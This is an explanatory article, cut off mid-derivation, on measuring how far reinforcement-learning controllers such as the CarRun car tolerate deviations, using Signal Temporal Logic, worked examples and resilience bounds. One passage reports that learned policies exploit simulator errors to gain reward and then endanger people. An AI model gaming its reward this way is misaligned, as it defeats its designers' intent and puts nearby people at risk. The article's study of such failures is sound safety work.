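# Tolerance of reinforcement-learning controllers to small deviations in cyber-physical systems

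## Learned controllers, simulators and timed requirements

A cyber-physical system is a physical process that software governs, such as a car with cruise control or a set of traffic signals. The controller is the part of the software that decides what to do next. Some controllers are neural networks that learn their task by trial and error in a simulator, a method called reinforcement learning. Because no simulator matches the physical system exactly, a controller that is safe in the simulator may be unsafe outside it. A controller's tolerance is roughly the range of changes in the system under which the controller still meets a stated requirement.

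CarRun is a small example of the problem. In this simulation, a four-wheeled car must drive down an avenue between two boundaries without crossing either or exceeding a speed limit. The car can pass through the boundaries without crashing. In *Tolerance of Reinforcement Learning Controllers against Deviations in Cyber Physical Systems*, Zhang, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) ran a trained controller under the default settings, and the car stayed within the boundaries and the speed limit. They then kept the same controller but changed the simulator's turn and speed multipliers, which determine how strongly the car responds to steering and speed commands. With these changes, the car drove erratically and crossed a boundary in at least one run.

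A real car has no dial for its turn multiplier, of course. It may have worn steering joints, though, or a motor that pulls harder than its data sheet promises, and either one changes how much movement a given command produces. Zhang and colleagues give the default pair of values as [20.0, 0.5]. (They label these the "turn" and the "steering" multiplier, which must be a slip, since one of the two scales the speed.)

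### The control loop

At each time step, the controller receives the state of the system, a list of numbers such as position and speed, and returns an action. The action helps determine the next state, and the process repeats until the run ends. CarRun is a task from *Bullet-Safety-Gym* (Gronauer, 2022), an open-source set of 16 simulated safety tasks. The car's own state consists of seven numbers, and its action consists of two, a target wheel speed and a target steering angle. A run lasts at most 500 steps.

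The usual mathematical description of such a loop is a Markov decision process, a tuple M = ⟨S, A, T, I, R⟩:

- S is the set of states and A the set of actions.
- T(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a takes the system from state s to state s′.
- I gives the probability of each initial state.
- R assigns a number, the reward, to each state.

"Markov" refers to the assumption that the next-state probabilities in T depend only on the current state and action, not on how the system reached that state. This assumption becomes a problem later, when requirements involve time.

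A deterministic policy π maps each state in S to a single action in A. A trajectory s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, … records one run, where each action is aₜ = π(sₜ). Two runs under the same policy can still differ because the initial state and the transitions are random. Zhang and colleagues therefore reason about the set of all trajectories the system can produce under the policy, which they write L(M‖π).

Reinforcement learning looks for the policy with the largest expected sum of rewards, E[Σ γᵗR(sₜ)], where γ is slightly below 1, so early rewards count a little more than late ones. In CarRun, the reward at each step is essentially how much closer the car has come to an imaginary target since the previous step. Zhang and colleagues took their training method for this car from Liu, Guo and colleagues (2022), who give the formula in *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational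 Perturbations*. In that paper, safety is measured separately by a cost, which increases by 1 for every step outside the boundaries and by another 1 for every step above the speed limit.

Zhang and colleagues treat the controller and the simulator as black boxes, meaning that an analyst can only feed in inputs and record outputs. Nobody can read the controller's behaviour off its weights. The CarRun policy of Liu and colleagues has two hidden layers of 128 units each, so 16,384 weights connect those two layers alone. The simulator's source code may be open, as CarRun's is, but a physics engine computes the next state by numerical steps, which does not give the analyst a formula for T that could be solved on paper. The analyst can instead run the loop many times and look for a run that breaks the requirement, which is the idea of falsification.

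### The reality gap

The reality gap is the difference between the simulator and the physical system. In *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025) object to treating it as a single gap and divide it into many smaller ones. Some are errors in parameters such as friction and mass, which are hard to measure and can drift as parts wear. Others come from the actuators, the motors and gears that turn commands into motion. Most simulators let a motor deliver the commanded torque immediately, whereas a real motor lags behind the command, its gears have play, and very small commands may produce no motion. When the battery's voltage drops, the maximum torque the motors can deliver drops too, but simulators rarely include this because the voltage depends on load, temperature and age.

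Sensors add their own errors. Many simulators imitate sensor noise with random numbers of a fixed spread, but real noise varies with motion and lighting, and each error tends to resemble the one before it. *Closing the Reality Gap* (2026), a study of robot hands, reports much the same sources of mismatch between simulation and reality from work on hardware: noisy estimates of an object's position, motor behaviour that the simulator leaves out, and simplified contact and friction.

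Training can make the gap between simulator and reality more harmful. A learner keeps whatever earns reward in the simulator, including tricks that work only because the simulator is wrong. Aljalbout and colleagues warn that a policy can score very well this way and then endanger the robot and people near it.

The same survey separates the reality gap from the performance gap, |J_sim(π) − J_real(π)|, where J is the expected sum of discounted rewards that policy π collects in simulation or in reality. According to the survey, nobody can remove the reality gap or needs to, provided that the policy performs about equally well in both. Similar performance seems to be the right criterion for a task such as covering ground quickly, but it is too weak for a safety requirement. A car that covers the same distance in both has a performance gap close to zero, even if it leaves its lane once in reality.

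Zhang and colleagues approximate the gap, rather than measure it, with a few adjustable parameters, such as CarRun's two multipliers. They then examine what happens as these parameters move away from their nominal values, for which the controller was designed. This suits friction, mass and steering strength, which are each a single number, but it suits a sagging battery less well unless someone first adds a battery model with adjustable parameters to the simulator. A finding about a controller's tolerance therefore applies only to differences that the chosen parameters can represent.

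### Why a reward is a poor substitute for a requirement

Putting a safety requirement into the reward may not ensure that the trained controller meets it. Suppose a vehicle must stop within 3 seconds of being ordered to, and the reward at each second is minus its speed, so that lower speeds give higher rewards. Here are two invented runs, with speeds in metres per second.

| Seconds since the order | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Total reward |
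|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run A | 12 | 10 | 6 | 0 | 0 | −28 |
| Run B | 12 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −18 |

Run B has the better total even though it is the run that violates the requirement, since the vehicle is still rolling at 3 seconds. The total is a sum, so braking hard at the start can make up for the failure at 3 seconds.

A heavy penalty for moving at the 3-second mark won't fix this if the state contains the speed but no clock. In run B, the speed is 1 at second 2, which is harmless, and 1 again at second 3, which is a violation, but R has to give both moments the same number. *TGPO* (2025), a paper on training policies for tasks with timing, gives a simpler example: to reach region A and then region B, a policy needs a record of whether it has already been to A.

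A reward is a poor substitute for a timed requirement, but it can work if the state includes memory. In the stopping example, it is enough to add the number of seconds since the order. For more complicated requirements, some researchers have added the whole recent history to the state, which becomes unmanageable when the time windows are long. Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai (2026), in *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic*, use a more compact automaton, a small machine translated from the requirement that tracks how far the run has got. They add the automaton's position and clock readings to the state, and prove that a policy which collects the maximum total reward of 1 satisfies the requirement with probability 1. The proof applies only to the system in which the policy collects that reward, so it does not carry over to a car whose steering responds differently.

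Limits on cost have a related problem, because a controller can meet them and still break a safety requirement. Safe reinforcement learning usually requires the expected total cost of a run to stay below a budget, which Gronauer sets at 25 for CarRun. The best learners that stayed within it averaged about 22 and kept only 23% of the reward that an unconstrained learner collected. An average cost of 22 means that the car spent at least 11 steps per run, on average, outside the lane or above the speed limit, and a single such step breaks a requirement never to do either.

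In *Robust Peak-cost Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Mukhopadhyay, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) make this complaint more generally, arguing that one severe violation can be catastrophic however small the total cost is. They instead limit the highest cost along a run, which is harder to train for. The common training method combines cost and reward using an adjustable weight, and they show that with a peak limit it may miss the best permitted policy, even in a process with two states. They add that a policy within its peak limit in simulation may exceed it after deployment, the same problem seen in CarRun.

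### Writing the requirement in Signal Temporal Logic

The alternative is to state the requirement directly and check runs against it. Signal Temporal Logic (STL) is a formal language for doing so. Its formulas describe a signal s, meaning one or more quantities that vary over time, such as the speed and position of a car. The smallest formula is a predicate, a condition μ(s(t)) > 0 on the signal at one moment. "Speed below 30", for instance, becomes 30 − speed > 0. The operators "not" (¬), "and" (∧), "or" (∨), "always" (□), "eventually" (◇) and "until" (U) build larger formulas out of predicates. The last three carry a time window [a, b], counted from the present moment. CarRun's requirement, with y for the sideways position, v for the velocity, and C₁ and C₂ for the two limits, is

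□(|y| < C₁ ∧ |v| < C₂),

where the missing window means that the condition must hold for the whole run.

In addition to a true-or-false verdict, STL has a robustness value, ρ(φ, s, t), which measures by how much the signal s satisfies or violates the formula φ at time t. The value is positive if the run satisfies the formula and negative if it violates it. It therefore distinguishes a car that keeps a metre from the boundary from one that comes within a centimetre of it, although both get the same verdict. Authors differ on whether a signal may reach a limit exactly, which matters only when ρ is 0. The value of a formula is calculated recursively from the values of its parts.

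| Formula | Meaning at time t | Robustness value |
|---|---|---|
| μ | the predicate holds now | μ(s(t)) |
| ¬φ | φ does not hold | −ρ(φ, s, t) |
| φ ∧ ψ | both hold | the smaller of ρ(φ, s, t) and ρ(ψ, s, t) |
| φ ∨ ψ | at least one holds | the larger of ρ(φ, s, t) and ρ(ψ, s, t) |
| □[a,b] φ | φ holds throughout the window | minimum of ρ(φ, s, t′) for t′ from t+a to t+b |
| ◇[a,b] φ | φ holds at some moment in the window | maximum of ρ(φ, s, t′) for t′ from t+a to t+b |
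| φ U[a,b] ψ | ψ holds at some moment t₁ in the window, and φ holds up to then | maximum over t₁ of the smaller of ρ(ψ, s, t₁) and the minimum of ρ(φ, s, t₂) for t₂ from t to t₁ |

For continuous signals, the minimum and maximum become an infimum and a supremum. "Eventually φ" (◇φ) is an abbreviation for "true until φ", and "always φ" (□φ) is an abbreviation for ¬◇¬φ, because a condition always holds exactly when it never fails.

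Suppose a hypothetical car must keep its speed at or below 30 metres per second for 10 seconds, written □[0,10](speed ≤ 30). Its speed starts at 20, rises to 28 and falls back to 22, so the margin 30 − speed is 10 at the start, 2 at the peak and 8 at the end. The "always" operator □ takes the minimum margin, so the robustness ρ is 2 and depends only on the peak. The "eventually" formula ◇[0,10](speed ≤ 30) would take the maximum and give 10.

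The stopping requirement is a more natural use of "eventually". If the vehicle counts as stopped when its speed is at most 0.5, the requirement is ◇[0,3](speed ≤ 0.5). For run A in the earlier table, the margins at seconds 0 to 3 are −11.5, −9.5, −5.5 and 0.5, so the robustness value ρ, which is their maximum, is 0.5. For run B they are −11.5, −3.5, −0.5 and −0.5, so ρ = −0.5. The robustness value ranks the two runs correctly, which the summed reward did not. A requirement to stop after every order during a minute's drive nests the operators: □[0,60](order → ◇[0,3](speed ≤ 0.5)), where "order → …" means "no order, or …".

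Whether a run violates a timed requirement can depend on where the time window ends. *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak, 2026) gives the example of a simulated car with automatic transmission that must not exceed a speed of 120 in its first 20 seconds. ρ is 120 minus the peak speed in that window. With full throttle throughout, the car passes 120 just before the window ends, so it violates the requirement and ρ is about −0.2. When the throttle input tapers off early, the peak speed in the window is 119.6 and ρ is about 0.4. This second run satisfies the requirement even though the car exceeds 120 shortly after the window ends.

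The value ρ does not measure how far a run's timing can shift before it violates a requirement. Run A satisfied the stopping requirement with a margin of 0.5, but if braking had begun one second later, the speed at the 3-second mark would have been 6. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Synthesis of Temporally-Robust Policies for Signal Temporal Logic Tasks using Reinforcement Learning*, treat this margin in time as a separate quantity, temporal robustness, and train policies for it. The choice of units can also affect ρ. In CarRun's formula, the "and" compares a margin in metres with a margin in metres per second, so which of them determines ρ depends partly on the units. And because ρ is computed from nested minima and maxima, its slope can change abruptly as a run changes, which is one reason why Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues describe the search for violations as a task for derivative-free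 methods.

### Robustness of a run and robustness of a controller

The robustness value ρ is computed for one run and one formula, but engineers call a controller robust when it keeps working as conditions change. A high ρ in the nominal system does not establish robustness in this second sense. Suppose one controller's worst run has ρ = 2 in the nominal system but ρ = −1 once the steering is 5% weaker, while another's worst run has ρ = 0.5 in the nominal system and stays above 0.3 until the steering has lost 20% of its strength. Most engineers would choose the second controller for a car, even though the first has the higher robustness value in the nominal system.

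The terminology in this line of work has changed for that reason. *Investigating Robustness in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Zhang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the CarRun research, used "robustness" for the property of the controller and renamed ρ the "STL satisfaction value" to distinguish the two. In its example, a controller balancing a pole on a cart kept the pole upright when each push on the cart had a force of 10 newtons, but let it fall when the force was 20 newtons. The 2024 paper returns to the customary name for ρ and calls the property of the controller its "tolerance".

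## Tolerance: the changes under which a requirement still holds

Cars of the same model differ in load, tyre wear and steering, and one controller has to drive them all. Zhang and colleagues describe such a family of systems by attaching a list of k numbers, δ, to the Markov decision process:

M^δ = ⟨S, A, T^δ, I^δ, R⟩

The states S, actions A and reward R are the same for every member of the family, while the transition probabilities T^δ and initial-state probabilities I^δ depend on δ. In CarRun, δ is the pair of multipliers, so k = 2, and the nominal value δ₀ is their default setting. For any fixed δ, M^δ is an ordinary Markov decision process, and δ stays constant throughout a run.

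In their definitions, Zhang and colleagues use "deviation" for the setting δ itself, such as [16, 0.4], rather than for its difference from the nominal setting. The nominal setting is therefore a deviation of size zero.

*A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes a closely related model, the contextual Markov decision process, in which a "context" determines the transitions and initial states and stays fixed during a run. The context may be a random seed or a list of parameters. For a self-driving car, it could include the weather, the location and the road surface. Unlike δ, the context may also alter the reward and what the controller observes. More importantly, the survey gives each context a probability and judges a policy by its average return over all of them, so a policy can score well and still fail in a few contexts. Tolerance assigns no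 probabilities to δ, so a setting under which the requirement fails lies outside the tolerance however rare that setting is.

### Kinds of deviation

Zhang and colleagues list four kinds of change that parameters can represent: environmental disturbances such as wind, internal changes such as a heavier vehicle, sensing errors, and actuation errors such as weak steering. They built six test systems with adjustable parameters. The last column below groups these parameters roughly by kind.

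| System | Task | Adjustable parameters | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | Balance a pole on a moving cart | Mass of the cart, mass and length of the pole, force of each push | Internal, actuation |
| Lunar lander | Land upright near a target | Wind, turbulence, gravity | Environment |
| CarCircle | Drive round a circle between two walls | Driving force, speed multiplier, steering multiplier | Actuation |
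| CarRun | Drive down an avenue | Speed multiplier, steering multiplier | Actuation |
| Adaptive cruise control | Keep a safe distance from the vehicle ahead | Mass of the car, lowest and highest acceleration of the vehicle ahead | Internal, environment |
| Water tank | Hold the water at a set level | Rates of flow into and out of the tank | Actuation, internal |

None of the six has an adjustable sensor error, although the definition allows for one. Sensor errors fit the definition slightly awkwardly, because T^δ describes how the system moves, and a faulty sensor changes only what the controller reads. They fit if the state contains both the true value and the sensor's reading, and the controller sees only the reading. T^δ can then make the two differ.

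Work on traffic signals has treated sensing more fully. *Sim2Signal* (2026), a set of tests for signal controllers, includes noisy readings, failed sensors and sensors that cover only a short stretch of road. It also includes a constant actuation delay, since many real signals show a countdown before a requested change takes effect, and changes the environment by varying how drivers follow the car in front.

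### The definitions

Let φ be a requirement in Signal Temporal Logic, π a policy, and M^δ‖π the system M^δ with π in control. The symbol ⊨ means "satisfies".

- **Definition 1.** The system can tolerate the deviation δ when M^δ‖π ⊨ φ.
- **Definition 2.** The tolerance of the controller is the maximal Δ ⊆ ℝᵏ such that M^δ‖π ⊨ φ for every δ ∈ Δ.

In words, Definition 1 is a pass-or-fail test of one setting, and Definition 2 collects the settings that pass. Both leave open what it means for a whole system to satisfy φ, since φ applies to a single run. Zhang and colleagues choose the strict reading, in which every possible run must satisfy the requirement, and restate the tolerance accordingly:

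- **Definition 4.** The tolerance of a policy π that strictly satisfies φ is the maximal Δ such that ρ(φ, s_σ, 0) ≥ 0 for every δ ∈ Δ and every σ ∈ L(M^δ‖π).

Here σ is any trajectory the controlled system can produce, and s_σ is the signal that records the states along it. The 0 means the formula applies from the start of the trajectory. A trajectory that exactly reaches a limit has ρ = 0 and counts as satisfying the requirement.

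"Maximal" needs no further explanation in this case. Each δ passes or fails by itself, so the union of two sets of passing settings is again a set of passing settings, and the largest one is simply the set of all δ that pass. It need not contain δ₀, because a badly trained controller may fail in the nominal system and pass elsewhere. (Zhang and colleagues also write Δ for the range of parameters under study, which can be confusing. Here it always means the tolerance.)

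*Safe Environmental Envelopes of Discrete Systems* (Meira-Góes, Dardik and colleagues, 2023) gives an earlier definition for discrete systems, under which there can be more than one maximum. It models the environment as a finite diagram of states and transitions, and a deviation as a set of extra transitions. Two such sets can each be harmless but cause a violation together, so there may be several largest harmless sets, none containing another. A small example in the paper has three.

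### A worked example

The following invented system is simple enough for its tolerance to be worked out by hand. Let x be a car's distance from the middle of its lane, in metres, and x′ the same distance one time step later. The car and its controller obey

x′ = ax + bu, with u = −0.8x.

The number a describes how the car drifts without steering. It is nominally 1.2, so an uncorrected error grows by 20% per step, as it might on a road that slopes away from the middle. The number b is the strength of the steering, nominally 1. The car starts at x₀ = 1 and must be within 10 centimetres of the middle at steps 3 to 10, written as □[3,10](|x| ≤ 0.1). Nothing is random and the start is fixed, so each setting of a and b produces exactly one run.

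Substituting the controller's formula into the car's gives x′ = ax − 0.8bx = cx, where c = a − 0.8b. Each step multiplies the distance by c, so after t steps x = cᵗ. With the nominal values, c = 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4 and the distances are 1, 0.4, 0.16, 0.064, 0.0256, … The distance keeps shrinking, so within the window it is largest at step 3, and ρ = 0.1 − 0.064 = 0.036.

More generally, ρ = 0.1 − |c|³ as long as |c| is below 1. The requirement holds when |c|³ ≤ 0.1, which means |c| ≤ 0.464. (If |c| is 1 or more, the distance never shrinks and the requirement fails.)

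Now let only the steering strength vary. With a = 1.2, the condition becomes −0.464 ≤ 1.2 − 0.8b ≤ 0.464, and solving for b gives

0.920 ≤ b ≤ 2.080.

The controller can tolerate a doubling of the steering strength but a loss of only 8%. At b = 2, c is −0.4, so the car crosses the middle of the lane at every step, but its distance from the middle shrinks at the same rate as before.

These limits depend on the requirement as well as the controller, so a controller's tolerance can only be stated for a given requirement. If the window opened at step 5 instead of step 3, |c| could be as large as 0.631, and the steering could lose 29% of its strength. If the car only had to return to the middle eventually, any |c| below 1 would be enough, and the steering could lose almost 75% of its strength.

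Because tolerance is a set, it may also be impossible to rank two controllers by it. If the stronger response u = −1.2x replaces u = −0.8x, the tolerated range of b becomes 0.613 to 1.387. The new controller copes with a 39% loss of steering strength, far more than the old one does, but unlike the old one it fails when the strength doubles. Meira-Góes and colleagues count one controller as at least as robust as another if each deviation the other can withstand is contained in one that it can withstand. Neither of these two controllers meets that standard relative to the other. An engineer who expects the steering to weaken with age would still prefer the second.

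### Small changes in two parameters

When a and b both vary, the tolerance is the set of pairs with |a − 0.8b| ≤ 0.464. On a graph with a and b as axes, these pairs form an infinitely long strip between the parallel lines a − 0.8b = 0.464 and a − 0.8b = −0.464. Some settings in and near the strip are as follows.

| Setting | a | b | c | Distance from the middle at step 3 | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
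| Nominal | 1.20 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.064 | 0.036 |
| a up 5% | 1.26 | 1.00 | 0.46 | 0.097 | 0.003 |
| b down 5% | 1.20 | 0.95 | 0.44 | 0.085 | 0.015 |
| a up 5%, b down 5% | 1.26 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.125 | −0.025 |
| a up 5%, b up 5% | 1.26 | 1.05 | 0.42 | 0.074 | 0.026 |
| Both equal to 2 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0.40 | 0.064 | 0.036 |

Suppose an engineer varies each parameter by 5% in both directions while holding the other at its nominal value. The car passes all four tests, but it fails when a is 5% too high and b is 5% too low. A stronger drift and a weaker steering response both raise c, and together they raise it past the limit.

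The nearest violation lies just beyond the edge of the strip, which is (0.464 − 0.4)/√(1² + 0.8²) ≈ 0.050 from the nominal point. The closest point on the edge is at a ≈ 1.239 and b ≈ 0.969, where both parameters have changed by only about 3%. If only one parameter changes, a can rise by 5.3% or b can fall by 8% before the requirement fails. One-parameter sweeps therefore miss the nearest violation and make the controller look safer than it is.

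In the last row, by contrast, a = b = 2 makes both the drift and the steering much stronger, and c is back at 0.4. The car follows exactly the same path as in the nominal system, although this setting is 1.28 away from the nominal one, more than 25 times as far as the nearest violation. Whether a deviation causes failure therefore depends on its direction as well as its size. Small deviations may still deserve the most attention because they are more likely to occur.

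The gap between single and joint changes can be far wider than in this example. *An Introduction to Disk Margins* (Seiler, Packard and Gahinet, 2020) discusses a simplified model of a spinning satellite with two control inputs, where the requirement is stability rather than a timed formula. If the strength of one input changes while the other stays nominal, the satellite remains stable however weak or strong the changed input becomes, as long as its sign does not reverse. But the satellite becomes unstable when one input is 10% too weak and the other 10% too strong. When both inputs vary independently, the satellite remains stable if each stays between 0.905 and 1.105 times its nominal strength.

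Seiler and colleagues add that controllers designed automatically by computer need particular care, because an optimiser can improve the margins for each kind of change taken alone while making the system more fragile to combined changes. They discuss classical control design, but a neural network trained on a reward seems at least as likely to have this weakness, because nothing in the training limits it to a simple form.

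### Tolerance in separate pieces

The changes a controller tolerates do not always form one connected set. Suppose a car has to pass an obstacle in the middle of a road. Its sideways position y must satisfy 1 ≤ |y| ≤ 3 as it passes, since it hits the obstacle if |y| < 1 and leaves the road if |y| > 3. In still air the controller steers the car past at y = 2, and a crosswind w shifts the car so that y = 2 + w.

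For w between −1 and 1, y lies between 1 and 3, and the car passes on its usual side. For w between −3 and −1, the car hits the obstacle. For w between −5 and −3, y lies between −3 and −1, and the wind carries the car safely past on the other side. The tolerance therefore consists of two separate intervals, [−1, 1] and [−5, −3].

A wind of −4 gives ρ = 1, the same value as in still air, but a wind of −2 drives the car into the middle of the obstacle. Testing only w = 0 and w = −4 therefore doesn't show that the winds between them are safe. Increasing the wind gradually and stopping at the first crash would show where the first safe interval ends, but would miss the second. The second may not be worth finding, since few people would rely on a wind to push the car round an obstacle.

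This tolerance splits because the requirement can be met in two different ways, but a tolerance can also split without such a choice. In *On Topological Properties of the Set of Stabilizing Feedback Gains*, Bu, Mesbahi and Mesbahi (2019) study linear systems, which are far simpler than a car driven by a neural network. The controller multiplies one measured quantity by a fixed number, the gain, and applies the result. They prove that the gains that keep a system with n state variables stable form at most ⌈n/2⌉ separate intervals (n/2, rounded up), and that this bound is tight. With four state variables, there can be two safe intervals with an unsafe one between them. A change in actuator strength has the same effect as a change in gain, so the tolerated strengths may also form separate intervals.

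### What constant parameters leave out

Since δ stays fixed during a run, it represents a steady crosswind better than a gust. In the example of the car in its lane, b = 2 gives c = −0.4. If the wind also shifts the car by d metres at every step, the next position is x′ = −0.4x + d. With a constant d of −0.04, the positions at steps 0 to 3 are 1, −0.44, 0.136 and −0.094, and the car stays within the limit from then on. It also satisfies the requirement with a constant d of +0.04. If d alternates between −0.04 and +0.04, each push is as strong as before, but the positions are 1, −0.44, 0.216 and −0.126, and the car violates the requirement at step 3.

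An attacker who could see the car would choose the same alternating pushes, each one moving the car further in the direction it was about to go. Because these pushes depend on the state, no constant value of d describes them.

One remedy is to make the parameter the size of the disturbance, δ, rather than the disturbance itself. The simulator then draws a new push at random from [−δ, δ] at each step. The alternating sequence is now one of the possible runs, and strict satisfaction requires every possible run to succeed, so the tolerated size falls. The car withstands a constant push of up to 0.047 in either direction, but only about 0.023 when the push may change at every step. Finding the bad sequence among the random ones is a separate problem.

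Research on robust Markov decision processes, where an imagined opponent called "nature" picks the transition probabilities, draws a similar distinction. Under static uncertainty, nature must repeat its earlier choice whenever a run returns to the same state and action; under dynamic uncertainty, it may choose anew each time. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) attributes these terms to Iyengar. *Solving robust MDPs as a sequence of static RL problems* (2024) states that the dynamic worst case is never milder than the static one. Iyengar proved that the two worst cases are equal for summed rewards when the policy depends only on the current state and nature can choose separately for each pair of state and action. The second condition fails for a parameter like steering strength, which has the same value in every state, so Iyengar's result does not justify using a constant δ to stand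 in for changing disturbances.

Parameters also cannot represent a mechanism that the simulator lacks. Besides the sagging battery, Aljalbout and colleagues mention robot frames that bend and vibrate under load, but most simulators treat the frames as rigid.

Even a search over every value of a and b can miss a failure caused by a delay that the simulator leaves out. Suppose that the car in its lane has the nominal a and b, but each reading takes one step to reach the controller, so that u depends on the previous x and the first command is zero. The positions become 1, 1.2, 0.64, −0.192 and −0.742, and ρ is about −0.64. In the original model every run has the form 1, c, c², c³, so no choice of a and b can produce the sequence 1, 1.2, 0.64. An analyst can add the delay to the simulator as another parameter, but only after someone has thought of it.

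Engineers can sometimes detect that a simulator is missing something by sending identical commands to it and to the hardware and comparing the responses, as *Physical AI* (2026) recommends. If no parameter settings make the two agree, the fault probably lies in the structure of the model. *Sim2Signal* has such a structural mismatch built in, because it trains controllers in one traffic simulator and tests them in another that stands in for the real city. The two simulators never match exactly, even before anyone changes a parameter.

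The transitions that Meira-Góes and colleagues add to an environment can represent some structural changes directly. They applied their method to a model of the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine whose design flaw gave several patients fatal overdoses. In the normal environment, a nurse selects a beam, presses "enter", waits for the "beam ready" message and fires, and the machine is safe under that routine. The added transitions represent structural changes to the routine, in which the nurse presses other keys or presses them in another order. The Therac-25 withstood strictly fewer such departures than its predecessor, the Therac-20, and the comparison exposed the software bug. However, the method needs a complete finite model of the machine, and nobody has one for a neural network steering a simulated car.

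A large tolerance is no evidence that the simulator is accurate. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026) says of robustness in general that stability under perturbations does not establish that a simulation corresponds to reality.

### Why the exact set is out of reach

The strip took only a few lines of algebra because the car and its controller were both formulas. More complicated formulas can also be manageable. In *Floating-point, exact and certified computation for control*, Katsamaki and Rouillier (2026) determine exactly which parameter values make certain systems stable when the equations are known polynomials. Stability can change only where the parameters cross certain curves, which divide the plane into regions. They compute these curves and test one point in each region, and the result holds for the entire region. For a filter with two parameters, the curves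 are three straight lines that cut the plane into seven regions, of which only the triangular one is stable. The computation takes only about a minute even for curves of total degree 250.

A black-box controller provides no such curves, so a test at one setting doesn't show whether the requirement holds at other settings, however close they are. Testing a grid of settings gives only a picture, as Katsamaki and Rouillier point out, and that picture may miss any region smaller than the grid spacing.

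Zhang and colleagues split the computation of the tolerance into two tasks and consider it intractable as a whole. The first task is to show that no possible run violates the requirement for a given δ. A single bad run proves that δ is outside the tolerance, but when transitions are random, no finite number of good runs proves that it is inside. For example, if one run in 10,000 fails, 100 random runs have about a 1% chance of including a failure. The second task is to find the largest set of settings that pass, which may have any shape, including separate pieces.

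The computing required grows quickly with the number of parameters. Zhang and colleagues mapped some of their systems by dividing a range of two parameters into a 20 × 20 grid and searching for the worst run in each of the 400 cells. They used the maps only as illustrations, because making them takes far more computing than their actual method. The cart-pole system has four parameters, so an equally fine grid would have 160,000 cells. At 100 runs per cell, the search would take 16 million runs and still would not prove any cell safe.

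Beaudin, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Learning-enabled Parameter Synthesis for Nonlinear Systems from Signal Temporal Logic*, describe the same trade-off in choosing parameters so that a system meets a requirement. Symbolic methods can produce whole sets of parameters with a guarantee, but they need the system's equations and cope poorly with many parameters, while simulation-based methods handle more parameters but give no guarantee. Beaudin and colleagues combine the two. They use simulated runs to find a promising setting, then compute every state the system could reach from the permitted starting points. This worked for systems with up to 18 parameters, but it still needs the equations, and each proof covers one parameter setting, which is a single point of the tolerance as the term is used here.

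Zhang and colleagues therefore start from an estimate of Δ, written Δ̂, rather than trying to compute or approximate Δ itself. They search the estimate, for example "steering strength within 10% of nominal", for a setting under which some run breaks the requirement. In the lane example, b = 0.91 would refute that estimate, since c is then 0.472 and the car is still 10.5 centimetres from the middle at step 3. If the search finds nothing, the estimate may be correct, or the search may have missed a violation.

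## Tolerance compared with resilience, and search compared with proof

In the lane example, the car could withstand sideways pushes of up to about 0.023 metres when the push could change at every step. Control theorists use the term resilience for this kind of limit on a disturbance that may vary from moment to moment. Tolerance also describes how much can change before a requirement fails, but it concerns parameters that stay constant during a run. Researchers on resilience prove a bound from the system's equations, whereas Zhang and colleagues study tolerance by running a simulator and looking for a failure.

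### Resilience as a single number

Saoud, Jagtap and Soudjani (2024), in *Temporal Logic Resilience for Dynamical Systems*, define resilience for systems that move in steps, x(k+1) = f(x(k)) + d(k). The function f covers the physics and any controller together, and d(k) is the disturbance at step k. Each component of d(k) may take any value between −ε and ε. Let ξ(x, ε) be the set of all runs from the starting state x under such disturbances. The resilience for a requirement ψ is

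g_ψ(x) = sup{ε ≥ 0 : every run in ξ(x, ε) satisfies ψ},

or 0 if the undisturbed run already violates ψ. Read the other way round, it is the size of the smallest disturbance that can break the requirement.

In the lane example with nominal values, x′ = 0.4x + d, so the position at step 3 is 0.064 + 0.16d₀ + 0.4d₁ + d₂. The worst case is three pushes of size ε in the same direction, which put the car at 0.064 + 1.56ε. This stays within the limit of 0.1 as long as ε is at most 0.036/1.56 ≈ 0.023. Later steps allow a larger ε.

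The 0.036 in that fraction is the robustness value ρ of the nominal run. Resilience is smaller here because each push also affects later steps, and the effects add up to 1.56 times the size of one push.

The resilience for "ψ₁ and ψ₂" is the smaller of the values for ψ₁ and ψ₂. For "ψ₁ or ψ₂", it is at least the larger value and can exceed both. In an example from Saoud and colleagues, two target squares share an edge, and the undisturbed run lands exactly on that edge. Even the smallest push can move the run out of either square, so the resilience for each square alone is 0. For "one square or the other", it is 0.5, because a push must be larger than 0.5 to make the run miss both.

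They compute resilience exactly for some linear systems, but only lower bounds for nonlinear ones. In one case, a 1,370-kilogram car follows another at a gap of 60 metres and a speed of 15 metres per second. For four steps, the gap must stay between 59.7 and 60.7 metres and the speed between 14.5 and 15.5 metres per second, and the car must finish inside a narrower range. When they replaced the equations with linear bounds, they got a lower bound of 0.0042 on the resilience. They then kept the nonlinear equations and used an SMT solver, which decides whether a set of logical and numerical conditions has a solution. This gave a lower bound of 0.0121, nearly three times as high. A low figure may therefore be due to a crude method rather than a fragile system.

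Saoud and colleagues take the system as given, whereas *Maximally Resilient Controllers under Temporal Logic Specifications* (2025) and *Resilient and Effort-Optimal Controller Synthesis under Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) look for the controller with the highest resilience.

### Computing resilience in continuous time

The 2024 definition uses discrete time steps, but Signal Temporal Logic can also describe signals in continuous time. The same three authors, with others, extended resilience to continuous time in *Temporal Logic Resilience for Continuous-Time Systems* (Das, Monir and colleagues, 2026). They mainly treat linear systems, ẋ = Ax + d, where ẋ is the rate of change of the state and no component of d(t) exceeds ε in size. Their method has three steps, which can be illustrated with an invented system, ẋ = −x + d, that starts at x = 1 and must satisfy □[3,10](|x| ≤ 0.1).

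The first step is to bound the disturbed run. Its position at time t is

e^{At}x₀ + ∫₀ᵗ e^{A(t−s)} d(s) ds,

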